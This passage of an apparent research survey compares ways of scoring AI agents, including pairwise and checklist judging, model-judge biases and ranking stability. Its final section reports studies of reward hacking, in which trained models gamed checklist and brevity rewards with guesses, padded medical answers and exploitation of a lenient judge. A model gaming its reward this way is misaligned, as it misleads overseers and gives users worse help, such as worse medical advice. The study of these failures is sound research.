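Evaluators often replace the lawyers with language models, which are much cheaper. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order of the legal work better with comparisons than with checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with checklists. Since length alone almost perfectly predicted the intended order, the 89.0% may partly reflect the model's bias toward long answers.

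Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, looked at a different question: how reliably a judge separates one system from another. When a judge scores answers one at a time, asking more questions averages out some errors, but not the judge's own taste for a particular system's style. The best reliability that a single judge can reach, however many questions it marks, is

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from the judge's leanings).

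With six current models as judges and scores from 0 to 5, this ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions, compared with 0.986 for pairwise verdicts. The pairwise test was much smaller, with 11 systems and four judges, and some of the systems were old and easy to tell apart. Without the oldest ones, the ceilings were 0.95 to 0.97. Pairwise comparisons are therefore probably more reliable, but the gain is modest when the questions for one-at-a-time scoring are well chosen.

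Judges can be reliable and still be consistently wrong. When article summaries were scored one at a time, using more articles and more judges raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised their rank correlation with human experts (Kendall's τ) only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Pairwise judging adds its own error because the order of the answers affects which one wins. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. For one system, the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could report an improvement of that size where none existed. Judging every pair in both orders removes the average advantage but requires twice as many judgments.

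A model judge may give different verdicts on the same answers with the same instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair, and on one question 56% did. When the models scored the answers separately, the average scores within a pair typically differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10, so the judges were often picking a winner between answers they rated almost the same. The pairs were deliberately close and the models are older, which makes this a hard test of consistency.

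This tendency to pick a winner can be useful because a judge that scores answers separately often gives two of them the same mark. In the scientific tasks of *Before the Action* (2026), 95% to 98% of checklist assessments were at least 4 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell good work from very good work. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested separate scoring and direct comparison on the same 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the judge's effective accuracy at choosing the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%.

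But direct comparison also magnifies differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that a model judge had ranked lower, making it more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to it about 35% of the time when comparing the answers directly, but only 9% of the time when scoring them separately. On another set, where both answers followed all the formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while direct comparisons tied at most 7.3% of the time.

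Judges are more sensitive to small differences when they compare two answers, whether or not those differences matter to the user. A judge comparing two hotels may notice that one is slightly quieter, even if both would pass a checklist item on noise. But when two agents book the same hotel, the judge may also favor the one that describes it more enthusiastically.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

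An evaluator can combine the two methods by keeping the checklist and asking which outcome is better on each criterion. Two hotels that are both quiet enough to pass no longer have to tie on quietness, and the evaluator can still see which hotel did better on each criterion.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 pairs of computer programs for which people had recorded a preference or a tie. The judge, an open-weight model called Qwen2.5-VL-32B, matched the human verdict 60.4% of the time when it compared the two programs overall. Agreement fell to 55.0% when it marked each program separately against a checklist, and rose to 61.8% when it compared the two programs on each criterion instead.

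Some of this 6.8-point gain may come from the way the verdicts were combined rather than from comparing. The first checklist method added up weighted marks, while the second had the model read the verdicts on all the criteria and decide which program was better overall. Leaving that decision to the model also brings back the problem that Pan and colleagues found with TradeoffBench, where judges settled conflicts between criteria without stating the trade-off. An evaluator can read the verdict on each criterion, but can't see how much each one counted toward the overall decision.

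Li and colleagues then had the judge model split any criterion that produced a tie into narrower ones and try again. The judge also assessed each criterion with the programs in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed, which raised agreement by one percentage point. Discarding only those verdicts, rather than the whole comparison, lets the others still count. The researchers gave the judge advice written by another model, based on cases where the judge and humans had chosen differently. With everything included, agreement reached 66.3%.

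The final system is 5.9 points better than asking the model which program it prefers, and about half of that gain came from the advice. Criteria seem to help only when the judge uses them to compare outcomes and has some idea of what people care about. Even then, the judge disagreed with the human verdict on a third of the pairs.

### Whose judgment counts?

So far, a verdict has counted as right if it matched a constructed order or someone's preference. But an agent works for a particular user, who may not want what the people on a panel want.

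Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters on MultiPref, where four people judge the helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness of each pair of chatbot answers and pick an overall favourite. They used the dominance rule to predict each person's overall favourite, first from that person's own marks and then from the average marks of the other three.

The comparison covered 2,707 pairs where both sets of marks produced a winner and the person had an overall favourite. The prediction was wrong in 16 cases (0.6%) using the person's own marks and in 780 (28.8%) using other people's marks. Both predictions used the same rule, without weights, so the increase came entirely from changing whose marks were used.

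On 2,175 pairs, using the marks of just one other person instead of the person's own raised the error rate by 29.4 percentage points, so averaging didn't cause the problem. A few eccentric people didn't account for it either. Across all eligible comparisons, the person's own marks predicted better for 73 of the 80 people and equally well for the other seven.

The 0.6% probably makes people's own marks look better than they are, since an overall preference for one answer can influence every mark, as in HUMAINE. Other people's marks also predicted choices better than a coin toss, which would have been wrong half the time. Still, when the other raters marked one answer better on some quality and worse on none, the person chose the other answer more than a quarter of the time.

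This test replaced marks, not overall verdicts, but the lawyers' comparisons suggest the same conclusion. Each lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on that task in only 66.2% of cases. Some of the disagreement may arise because lawyers generally saw different versions of the responses.

A larger panel measures more precisely what most people prefer, but an individual user may still disagree. Knowing that 70% of people prefer hotel B to hotel A won't help a user who can't sleep with traffic outside. The near-perfect pooled order in *JudgmentBench* shows what lawyers prefer overall, but a client who wants a two-page answer might reverse it. Before using a panel's scores to choose an agent for one person, an evaluator can show that person a few pairs of outcomes and count how often they agree with the panel.

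## How often does the choice of metric change which agent comes out ahead?

Published rankings of agents often change with the metric, but few of these changes show one agent clearly ahead on one metric and clearly behind on the other, which a real reversal requires. Two metrics can rank the same agents differently because they measure different things, or because the agents are so close that the order is down to chance.

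### Average and strict scores

*ACCORD* allows a direct comparison because it scores the same purchases and bookings both ways. Besides soft preferences and impossible ones with a fallback, its simulated users have two other kinds. They have firm but unstated preferences, such as a shoe size they give only when asked. They also have *triggered* preferences, which they form only when the agent mentions a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe.

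The *task score* is the average degree of satisfaction, with unfinished tasks counted as zero. The strict rate counts a fallback as complete success but an unmet soft preference as a failure, even though the user was flexible about it.

On the travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly tied on the task score, with 0.810 and 0.802, but Claude met every preference on 21% of tasks and DeepSeek on 13%. This 8-point gap could be luck, depending on how many times the researchers ran each task. The paper's text says once, but the caption of its main results says three times. With 100 tasks and one run each, a rough 95% interval for the gap is −2 to 18 points, which includes zero. With three independent runs each, it would be 2 to 14. Some of the published rates, such as 15.7%, can't come from 100 single runs, but 13% and 21% could.

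On the shopping tasks, Llama-3.1-70B was far behind GPT-4.1 on the task score (0.464 to 0.619) but slightly ahead on the strict rate (17.0% to 15.7%). The 1.3-point lead is much too small to trust, so the large gap in task score disappears under the strict rate but doesn't reverse. This is mainly because Llama bought nothing in 28% of the scenarios, compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1. An unfinished purchase lowers the task score for that scenario by roughly two thirds of a point on average. It lowers the strict rate much less, because the agent would probably have missed some preference anyway.

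Running all five models with two different prompts on both kinds of task gives four rankings per metric and 40 pairs of models to compare. The task score and the strict rate ordered four of these pairs differently, and there was a tie on one more. In each of the four reversed pairs, the models' strict rates were within 4 points of each other, too close to tell which model did better. Claude came first on both metrics for every combination of prompt and task.

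Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the metric. The second prompt made the model decide before each step whether to ask the user about an uncertainty. It reversed the order of four of 20 pairs on the task score, partly because DeepSeek asked so many questions on the travel tasks that it finished only 57% of them. DeepSeek's task score fell from 0.802 to 0.440, which moved it from second place to fourth.

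Different weights for the four kinds of preference could also reorder the two leading agents on the travel tasks. With the standard prompt, Claude did better on firm preferences (0.884 to 0.868) and impossible ones (0.614 to 0.575), while DeepSeek did better on soft ones (0.949 to 0.928) and triggered ones (0.657 to 0.651). An evaluator who cared mainly about soft preferences would put DeepSeek slightly ahead. On the shopping tasks that each agent finished, Claude scored highest on all four kinds, so it would rank first under any set of positive weights.

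All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score much higher, so the results are more useful as evidence about the metrics than about the models. Average and strict scores don't always agree on the leader. In Vasileva's writing tasks, Llama 3.1 405B was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the average but far behind on the strict rate.

### Scores and comparisons

Replacing scores with pairwise comparisons is a bigger change. *Before the Action* tests it on 15 models that suggest hypotheses worth investigating, such as the cause of a server failure. The same judge applies the same six criteria under both methods, so the test isolates the effect of the method well, although it doesn't measure how well models satisfy user preferences. The full ranking has 31 entries. Each model appears twice, with and without a set of analytical techniques, and the remaining entry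 is a reference answer based on the experts' original reports.

Switching from comparisons to scores from 1 to 5 changed the rank of 28 of the 31 entries. The top three each fell three places, and the reference answer rose from eighth to first. Within the six subject areas, Kendall's τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.52 to 0.82.

With so many closely matched entries, though, almost any change would alter the rank of most of them, so it is useful to compare the effect of changing the method with that of changing the judge. A second judge model compared 16 of the entries: the reference answer and the models without the techniques. In the overall ranking, changing the judge moved nine of the 16 and reversed eight of the 120 pairs. Using scores instead of comparisons moved 12 and reversed 17 pairs, about twice as many.

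Among the models, the leader changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4. But these two and Claude Opus 4.6 had each won between 70.7% and 71.4% of their comparisons, so they were effectively tied.

GPT-5.4-mini is a better candidate for a real difference. It came 13th and 12th in the two judges' comparisons but eighth on the scores. In financial analysis it scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (4.34 to 4.25), which ranked far above it in the comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher on basing its hypotheses on the evidence, while Opus scored slightly higher on insight, breadth and usefulness. A judge comparing whole answers may have given more weight to those three qualities, or to something that no criterion covered.

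Human experts made 1,500 comparisons in three of the subject areas, and their overall ranking agreed closely with the first judge's (τ = 0.90). But in biomedicine τ was only 0.53, about as low as the lowest agreement between comparisons and scores. The experts didn't score answers one at a time, so it's unclear whether people's rankings would change with the method as much as the model's did.

Huang and colleagues ranked eleven agents on their app designs, once by comparisons and once by a checklist. The judges also differed, since designers made the comparisons and language models applied the checklist. The two rankings had a τ of 0.764. They agreed exactly on the top four and the bottom two agents, and every reversal was among the five in the middle.

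Among those five agents, the designers ranked nine pairs without a tie, and the checklist reversed six of them. The designers ranked Qwen 3.8 Max second of the five, but the checklist ranked it last. Fable 5.1 came first on the checklist and tied for last with the designers. But the designers' win rates for all five were between 46.8% and 49.5%. All the published win rates are multiples of 1/432, which suggests about 432 comparisons per agent. With that many comparisons, a gap of under three points could easily be chance.

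The agreement here is much closer than in JudgmentBench, where lawyers' checklist scores barely followed the order that their comparisons recovered. One reason may be that the design agents differed more, since an agent that is better in almost every way will lead on almost any sensible metric. The best design agent won 78% of its comparisons and the worst won 14%.

### Different weights for the same results

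Rankings often change even less when the evaluator changes only the weights, keeping the same criteria and marks. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial questions that required looking up data with tools. Its nine metrics cover things such as tool choice, wasted steps and answer correctness. The overall score is an unweighted average of the nine, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.788, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.750 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.737.

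The researchers dropped each metric in turn, gave groups of metrics equal weight, and replaced the average with the median. The same three models stayed on top every time, and Kendall's τ with the original ranking was never below 0.974. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a τ that high means no variation reversed the order of more than one pair. Changing the judge reversed two pairs, including the models in second and third place.

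These variations are mild, because dropping one of nine metrics doesn't change the total much if the other eight mostly favour the same models. But an evaluator who looked only at whether the final answer was correct would choose a different winner. GPT-5.4 scored 3.00 out of 5 on correctness and both Claude models scored 2.65. With the second judge, GPT-5.4 scored 2.60 and the Claude models about 1.93. On 800 questions with marks from 1 to 5, the standard error of such a gap is about 0.1 at most, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to luck. The ranking reverses on whether the agent's steps followed a logical order, where Opus led GPT-5.4 just as clearly, by 4.51 to 3.71.

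GPT-5.4 would overtake Opus overall only if correctness made up about 48% of the total weight instead of 11%. Many people who ask an agent a financial question would probably weight correctness at least that heavily. Opus's advantage on the other metrics may also depend on the reference solutions that several of them use. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these solutions and experts then reviewed them, so a model that supplied more of them might have an advantage.

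*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly stable leader among ten agents that wrote financial research reports. The researchers built their checklist from 3,079 reports by Chinese analysts, sorted into 99 types. A checklist question such as "Can this firm's advantage over its competitors last?" is a *consensus* question if most expert reports of a given type address it, and a *differentiating* question if fewer do. Differentiating questions count twice as much because the researchers consider them a sign of deeper analysis.

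Claude Opus 5.5 came first with these weights and with five alternatives, including equal weights and weights based on how often experts address a question. It lost first place only when the researchers dropped the differentiating questions. GLM-5.3 then led with 67.4 points out of 100, followed by Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro with 67.3 and Claude with 67.1. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, GLM led on the remaining questions in 39% of samples, Doubao in 34% and Claude in 21%, so the result is closer to a three-way tie than a clear win for GLM.

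Claude's overall lead over GLM is also uncertain, at 2.0 points with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 4.7. All the weightings use the same reports, so if the tasks happened to suit Claude, it would benefit under most weightings. An agent that leads under every weighting may still not lead on a new set of tasks.

The choice of questions had a larger effect than the choice of weights. A single expert report covers about half of the questions for its type. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions addressed by one randomly chosen report per type, the leader changed in 24% of draws. When they chose the same number of questions at random, the leader changed in 7%, so having fewer questions explains only part of the effect. With three reports per type, the leader never changed.

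The overall winner is also often not the best agent on a particular task. When the researchers scored agents using only questions from the report each task was based on, the leader changed on 50% of tasks. It changed on 45% with the same number of random questions, so most of these changes probably reflect how few questions each task has.

More elaborate formulas may not help much either. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of combining the same criteria. The simplest gave each criterion a weight based on its importance, rated from 1 to 5. The others arranged the criteria in a hierarchy, used a different weighting method, or did both. With one judge, the simplest method picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time, and the others did so between 72.2% and 72.6% of the time. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% for the simplest method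 and between 71.3% and 73.3% for the others.

This test measured how often each formula picked the better answer, not how it ranked agents. Two formulas can be right equally often and still rank different agents first. Yang and colleagues found somewhat larger gains from comparing criteria in pairs, but neither result suggests that a more sophisticated formula makes up for poor criteria.

The rank correlations show that the size of the effect depends on what the evaluator changes. The research hypothesis rows cover the 16 entries that both judges compared.

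| Task | What changed | Entries | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hypotheses | Judge | 16 | 0.87 |
| Research hypotheses | Scores instead of comparisons | 16 | 0.72 |
| App designs | Checklist scores instead of designers' comparisons | 11 | 0.76 |
| Financial questions | Judge | 13 | 0.95 |
| Financial questions | Weights or formula | 13 | 0.97 or higher |
| Financial reports | Judge | 10 | 0.87 |
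| Financial reports | Weights | 10 | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| Financial reports | Consensus questions only | 10 | 0.60 |
| Financial reports | Questions from one expert report per type | 10 | 0.69 on average |

The τ values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, because τ also depends on how close the agents' scores are. In the financial reports, the agents in third to seventh place were within 1.5 points of each other, so even a small change could reorder them.

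### Who marks the runs, and what they cost

Metrics can also differ in who or what judges whether an agent succeeded. A different Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed published results from several agent benchmarks. One of them, AgentRewardBench, has 1,302 recorded attempts at web tasks by four older agents. Experts, a program and the language model GPT-4o-mini each marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

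Experts rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best agent, while the GPT-4o-mini judge rated GPT-4o the best. The experts marked 33.9% of Claude's attempts and 32.8% of GPT-4o's as successful, so a small bias in the judge was enough to change the winner. GPT-4o-mini may be biased towards GPT-4o because both come from OpenAI.

GPT-4o-mini overestimated the success rate by 7.9 percentage points and accepted 18% of the attempts that the experts had marked as failures. The program underestimated it by 8.6 points and rejected 42% of the attempts that the experts had passed. Even so, each automatic method reversed the order of only one of the six pairs of agents. An error that changes all agents' scores by about the same amount doesn't change their order.

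Including the cost can change the winner even when everyone agrees on which runs succeeded. For tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Huang subtracted a penalty for each dollar an agent spent:

utility = success rate − λ × cost per conversation in dollars.

Among four systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led when λ was below 0.0514, and the cheaper o4-mini led above that. Claude was therefore the better choice for a company that valued a successful conversation at more than about $19 (1/0.0514). The order changes here because companies have different priorities, not because one of the metrics is wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because the differences in success rate between these systems were too small to be sure of.

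The rules of the test had much larger effects. Counting a task as a success if at least one of four attempts succeeded raised the scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. In one group of tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% depending on the mode it ran in, so an evaluator who compared results from different modes could get almost any ranking.

### Differences too small to settle

Many rankings have no clear order that a change of metric could reverse. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Huang compared its ten highest-scoring systems, which form 45 pairs, and gave every project equal weight to avoid favouring systems that suited the largest projects. Huang counted a pair's order as settled only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero and the gap was at least two percentage points.

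Of the 45 pairs, 39 were unresolved, five were stable, and one had a result that depended on the weight given to each project. With 45 comparisons, some differences can look clear by chance. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, none of the pairs was settled.

Equal weights changed the leader. A system from TRAE solved 78.8% of the tasks, just behind two others at 79.2%. With equal weights, it led with 78.0%, while one of those two fell to 76.8%. The intervals for both systems were about 15 points wide, so the change in leader is almost no evidence of which system is better.

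The result partly reflects Huang's choice to compare the ten best of 134 submissions, which are bound to be close. The best and worst would be easy to tell apart. Huang also checked the top 12 systems on a leaderboard called Open Agent, and all 66 pairs kept their order. But Open Agent publishes only overall results for each benchmark, so Huang couldn't test how much the order depended on individual tasks.

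On AgentRewardBench, four of the six pairs were stable when Huang gave three groups of tasks equal weight. Claude always stayed first when those weights changed slightly, although its lead was sometimes under two points. Overall, Huang found close comparisons were more often unresolved than reversed. Evaluators who report that two metrics disagree therefore need to show that at least one metric can distinguish the agents.

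### Simulated and real users

A ranking of agents based on simulated users might not hold for real ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Simulation* that language models are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents.

An unreliable simulator doesn't necessarily change how agents rank, as the automatic judges on AgentRewardBench show. If every agent scored ten points lower with real people, the ranking would stay the same, but it would change if the simulator's behavior suited some agents better than others.

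*ACCORD*'s simulated users follow rules that could affect which agent comes out ahead. They reveal an unstated preference only if the agent asks about it, and never volunteer several at once. They mention a triggered preference only when the agent brings up that exact feature. These rules keep the test consistent, but they reward agents that ask many questions. In the travel tasks with the standard prompt, the two leading agents, DeepSeek and Claude, sent the user an average of 4.7 and 4.5 messages per task, while the two GPT models sent about two.

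Some real travellers might list every wish in their first message, which would help the agents that ask fewer questions. Others might get annoyed by the fourth question, and *ACCORD* doesn't measure frustration. Either of these could narrow the gap between the agents.

GPT-5.1 played the user in all of *ACCORD*'s experiments and was also one of the five agents. The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions for the user role about equally well, but they chose GPT-5.1 because it was cheaper. Using one simulator for every agent is fair in one sense, but the results can't show whether the ranking depends on the simulator. Repeating some of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user would test that, and repeating them with people would show whether the ranking under either simulator matches the ranking with real users.

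## What happens when agents are trained on the score?

Developers also use scores to train agents, and a formula that ranks finished work acceptably can do damage when used this way. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks many times and gets a number, the *reward*, for each attempt. A training program then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The exact scoring formula often matters little for finished answers, because an agent that does better on one criterion tends to do better on others too. Training on the score changes the answers and can break that pattern by improving whatever raises the score fastest.

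### The pull of easy criteria

If an agent meets preference *j* with probability *pⱼ*, its expected weighted sum is Σ *wⱼpⱼ*. Raising *pⱼ* by ten percentage points adds 0.1 × *wⱼ* to this sum, however hard the improvement is to achieve.

Suppose a booking agent finds a quiet hotel 40% of the time, one with breakfast 50% of the time and one with a gym 20% of the time. Learning to check reviews for complaints about noise would raise the chance of a quiet hotel to 50% and add 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 to the expected score. Learning to tick the site's boxes for breakfast and a gym would raise the chance of each to 100% and add 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.18. Suppose also that most hotels with gyms are on busy roads, so ticking the boxes cuts the chance of a quiet hotel to 20%. That lowers the score by 0.09, but the net gain of 0.09 is still twice the gain from checking reviews. Training would therefore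 favour ticking the boxes, although the agent would then find a quiet hotel, the user's most important wish, half as often as before.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for a simple model with two rewards. An easy way of answering always earns the minor reward, such as a point for brevity. A hard way earns the main reward, such as a point for a correct answer, with probability ρ. If no answer can earn both, the easy way averages 1 point and the hard way ρ, so the easy way scores higher unless the hard way never fails. Under an idealised version of a common training algorithm, the model always ends up answering the easy way, even if it initially favoured the hard one. This remains true when some answers earn both points, and for any formula for combining the rewards that treats them alike and gives more for one success than for none.

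They found the same problem in practice. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, only on the correctness of its maths answers, it solved 63.4% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. When they added an equal reward for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it solved 22.0%. Its answers shrank to about nine tokens, only enough for a guess.

A smaller weight on brevity didn't fix this. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the model solved 21.3%. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, the rewards differ only in the brevity bonus, and after rescaling, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

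Li and colleagues instead rewarded brevity only in correct answers. A wrong answer earned 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. After training on this score, the model solved 58.1% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. This works when one goal clearly comes first, but a traveller with several soft preferences may have no such goal.

When a model is trained on a sum of several scores, evaluating it with the same sum can hide a loss of accuracy. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B on an equally weighted sum of accuracy, correct formatting and length control. Its average accuracy on three maths tests fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the mean of the three scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. A method that shifted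 weight toward lagging criteria during training raised accuracy to 60.7%, but its mean score was only 66.8, so an evaluator using the mean would have picked the less accurate model. Training on the equally weighted sum isn't always harmful, though, as it raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

### A medical checklist that made answers worse

Those tests used only two or three rewards. In a September 2026 study of ProRubric, a method for turning checklists into rewards, its developers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions that each had a checklist of about 30 criteria. A judge model marked every criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of its marks.

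They tested the result on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria from physicians. *Coverage* was the score on each question's detailed checklist, and *appropriateness* was the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer communicates an emergency clearly or asks for missing information. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

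One test message reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion was that emergency advice should not be so wordy that it could distract a parent from seeking care.

The developers saw the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding sound medical material that no criterion asked for raised it by 22.7, probably because the material happened to satisfy some criteria anyway. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

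Two judges then compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing any checklist. Each judged 300 pairs in both orders, and a win counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the untrained model's answer in 136 pairs and the trained model's in 71. GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's answer in 229 pairs and the trained model's in 16.

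*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had found the same reversal in May with a different model. Three leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the checklist, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

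### Length, judges and weights

The ProRubric developers tested several other explanations for the drop in appropriateness, including answer length. Training had increased the average answer from 3,000 to 11,700 characters, so they halved the maximum length and trained again. The average fell to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. These answers were still more than twice the original length, so this test alone doesn't rule out length as the cause. But answers from a model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters and scored 36.8 for appropriateness, so length can't be the whole explanation.

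Appropriateness scores fell under all three judges, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the main scores, agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1). GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores, and under it appropriateness also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training, appropriateness fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8, and coverage rose much more. One likely reason is that the model had learned to exploit that family's leniency. Testing a trained agent with a close relative of its training judge may therefore miss most of the harm.

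Mahmoud and colleagues measured how training magnifies a judge's mistakes. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, which might be good enough to rank finished answers. They then used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

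Changing the weights didn't help the summed checklist either. The ProRubric developers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless medical tests, but appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before. Strongly penalising drift from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose by less than two points, so the model avoided harm mainly because it learned little.

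The same checklists did no such damage when the developers used them only to select finished answers. They trained another copy of the model to imitate example answers, each of which had the highest checklist score out of six, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. This suggests that the criteria weren't the main problem. It doesn't prove that selecting by checklist score helped, because the examples may have been better than anything Qwen3-4B would have written.

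### Groups that count only as a whole

ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives each a *failure clause*, a description of what would make an answer fail the whole group. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold and its failure clause doesn't apply:

reward = Σₖ *Wₖcₖ* / Σₖ *Wₖ*, where *cₖ* = (1 − *fₖ*) × Πⱼ *sⱼ*

Here *Wₖ* is the total weight of the criteria in group *k*, and the product multiplies their pass/fail marks *sⱼ*. *fₖ* is 1 if the failure clause applies and 0 otherwise. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on it.

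One training question comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Under the weighted sum, an answer that doesn't list urgent warning signs loses 10 points, or 4% of the total. ProRubric uses four groups for this question, and the group for recognising an emergency has a weight of 59. An answer that doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation fails that whole group and loses 25% of the total.

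| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered slightly more. Strictness doesn't seem essential, because having a judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked just as well. In all three versions, no criterion earned points by itself, so the model gained less by mentioning one more item.

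All three still left the model far below its untrained score on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so it still rewards extra material that completes another group. Judges without a checklist disagreed about whether the training had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's by 132 to 64, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's by 162 to 40.

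Mahmoud and colleagues have another explanation for the reversal. In their checklists, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding faults or being correct. Checklist writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but they can hardly list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. If this explains the reversal, missing criteria matter more than the formula.

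The ProRubric results support both explanations. When the developers added one criterion requiring the answer to stay on topic and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The new criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so the test favors it. Still, adding it to the weighted sum helped almost as much as changing the formula, and doing both helped most.

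Other remedies also stop minor criteria from making up for essential ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, much as Yan and colleagues use prerequisites when scoring code.

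### Where the sum did little harm

The ProRubric developers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and creative writing, using four general criteria for appropriateness, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training on the weighted sum lowered the appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative writing.

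Two judges without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, almost always preferred the trained model's writing. Both also preferred its dialogue, despite its lower appropriateness score. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because its answers were more complete, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model by 151 to 15.

Part of the difference may come from how easily a model can satisfy the criteria. In medicine, mentioning an item without analysing it raised the score about a third as much as adding substance did, but in writing and science it had no detectable effect. A science criterion might require deriving a particular energy threshold, which a mention alone can't satisfy. The developers don't know why writing improved. The science checklists were also much shorter, so the developers can't separate the effect of the subject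 from that of the checklist.

All this evidence concerns shared standards, mostly clinical ones, so applying it to personal preferences is an inference. A booking agent would have the same incentive to pursue easy criteria, but the strength of that incentive depends on the task. For example, an agent can't raise its score just by mentioning a gym if a program checks the hotel's database, but a model judge that reads the agent's description of the hotel would be easier to exploit.

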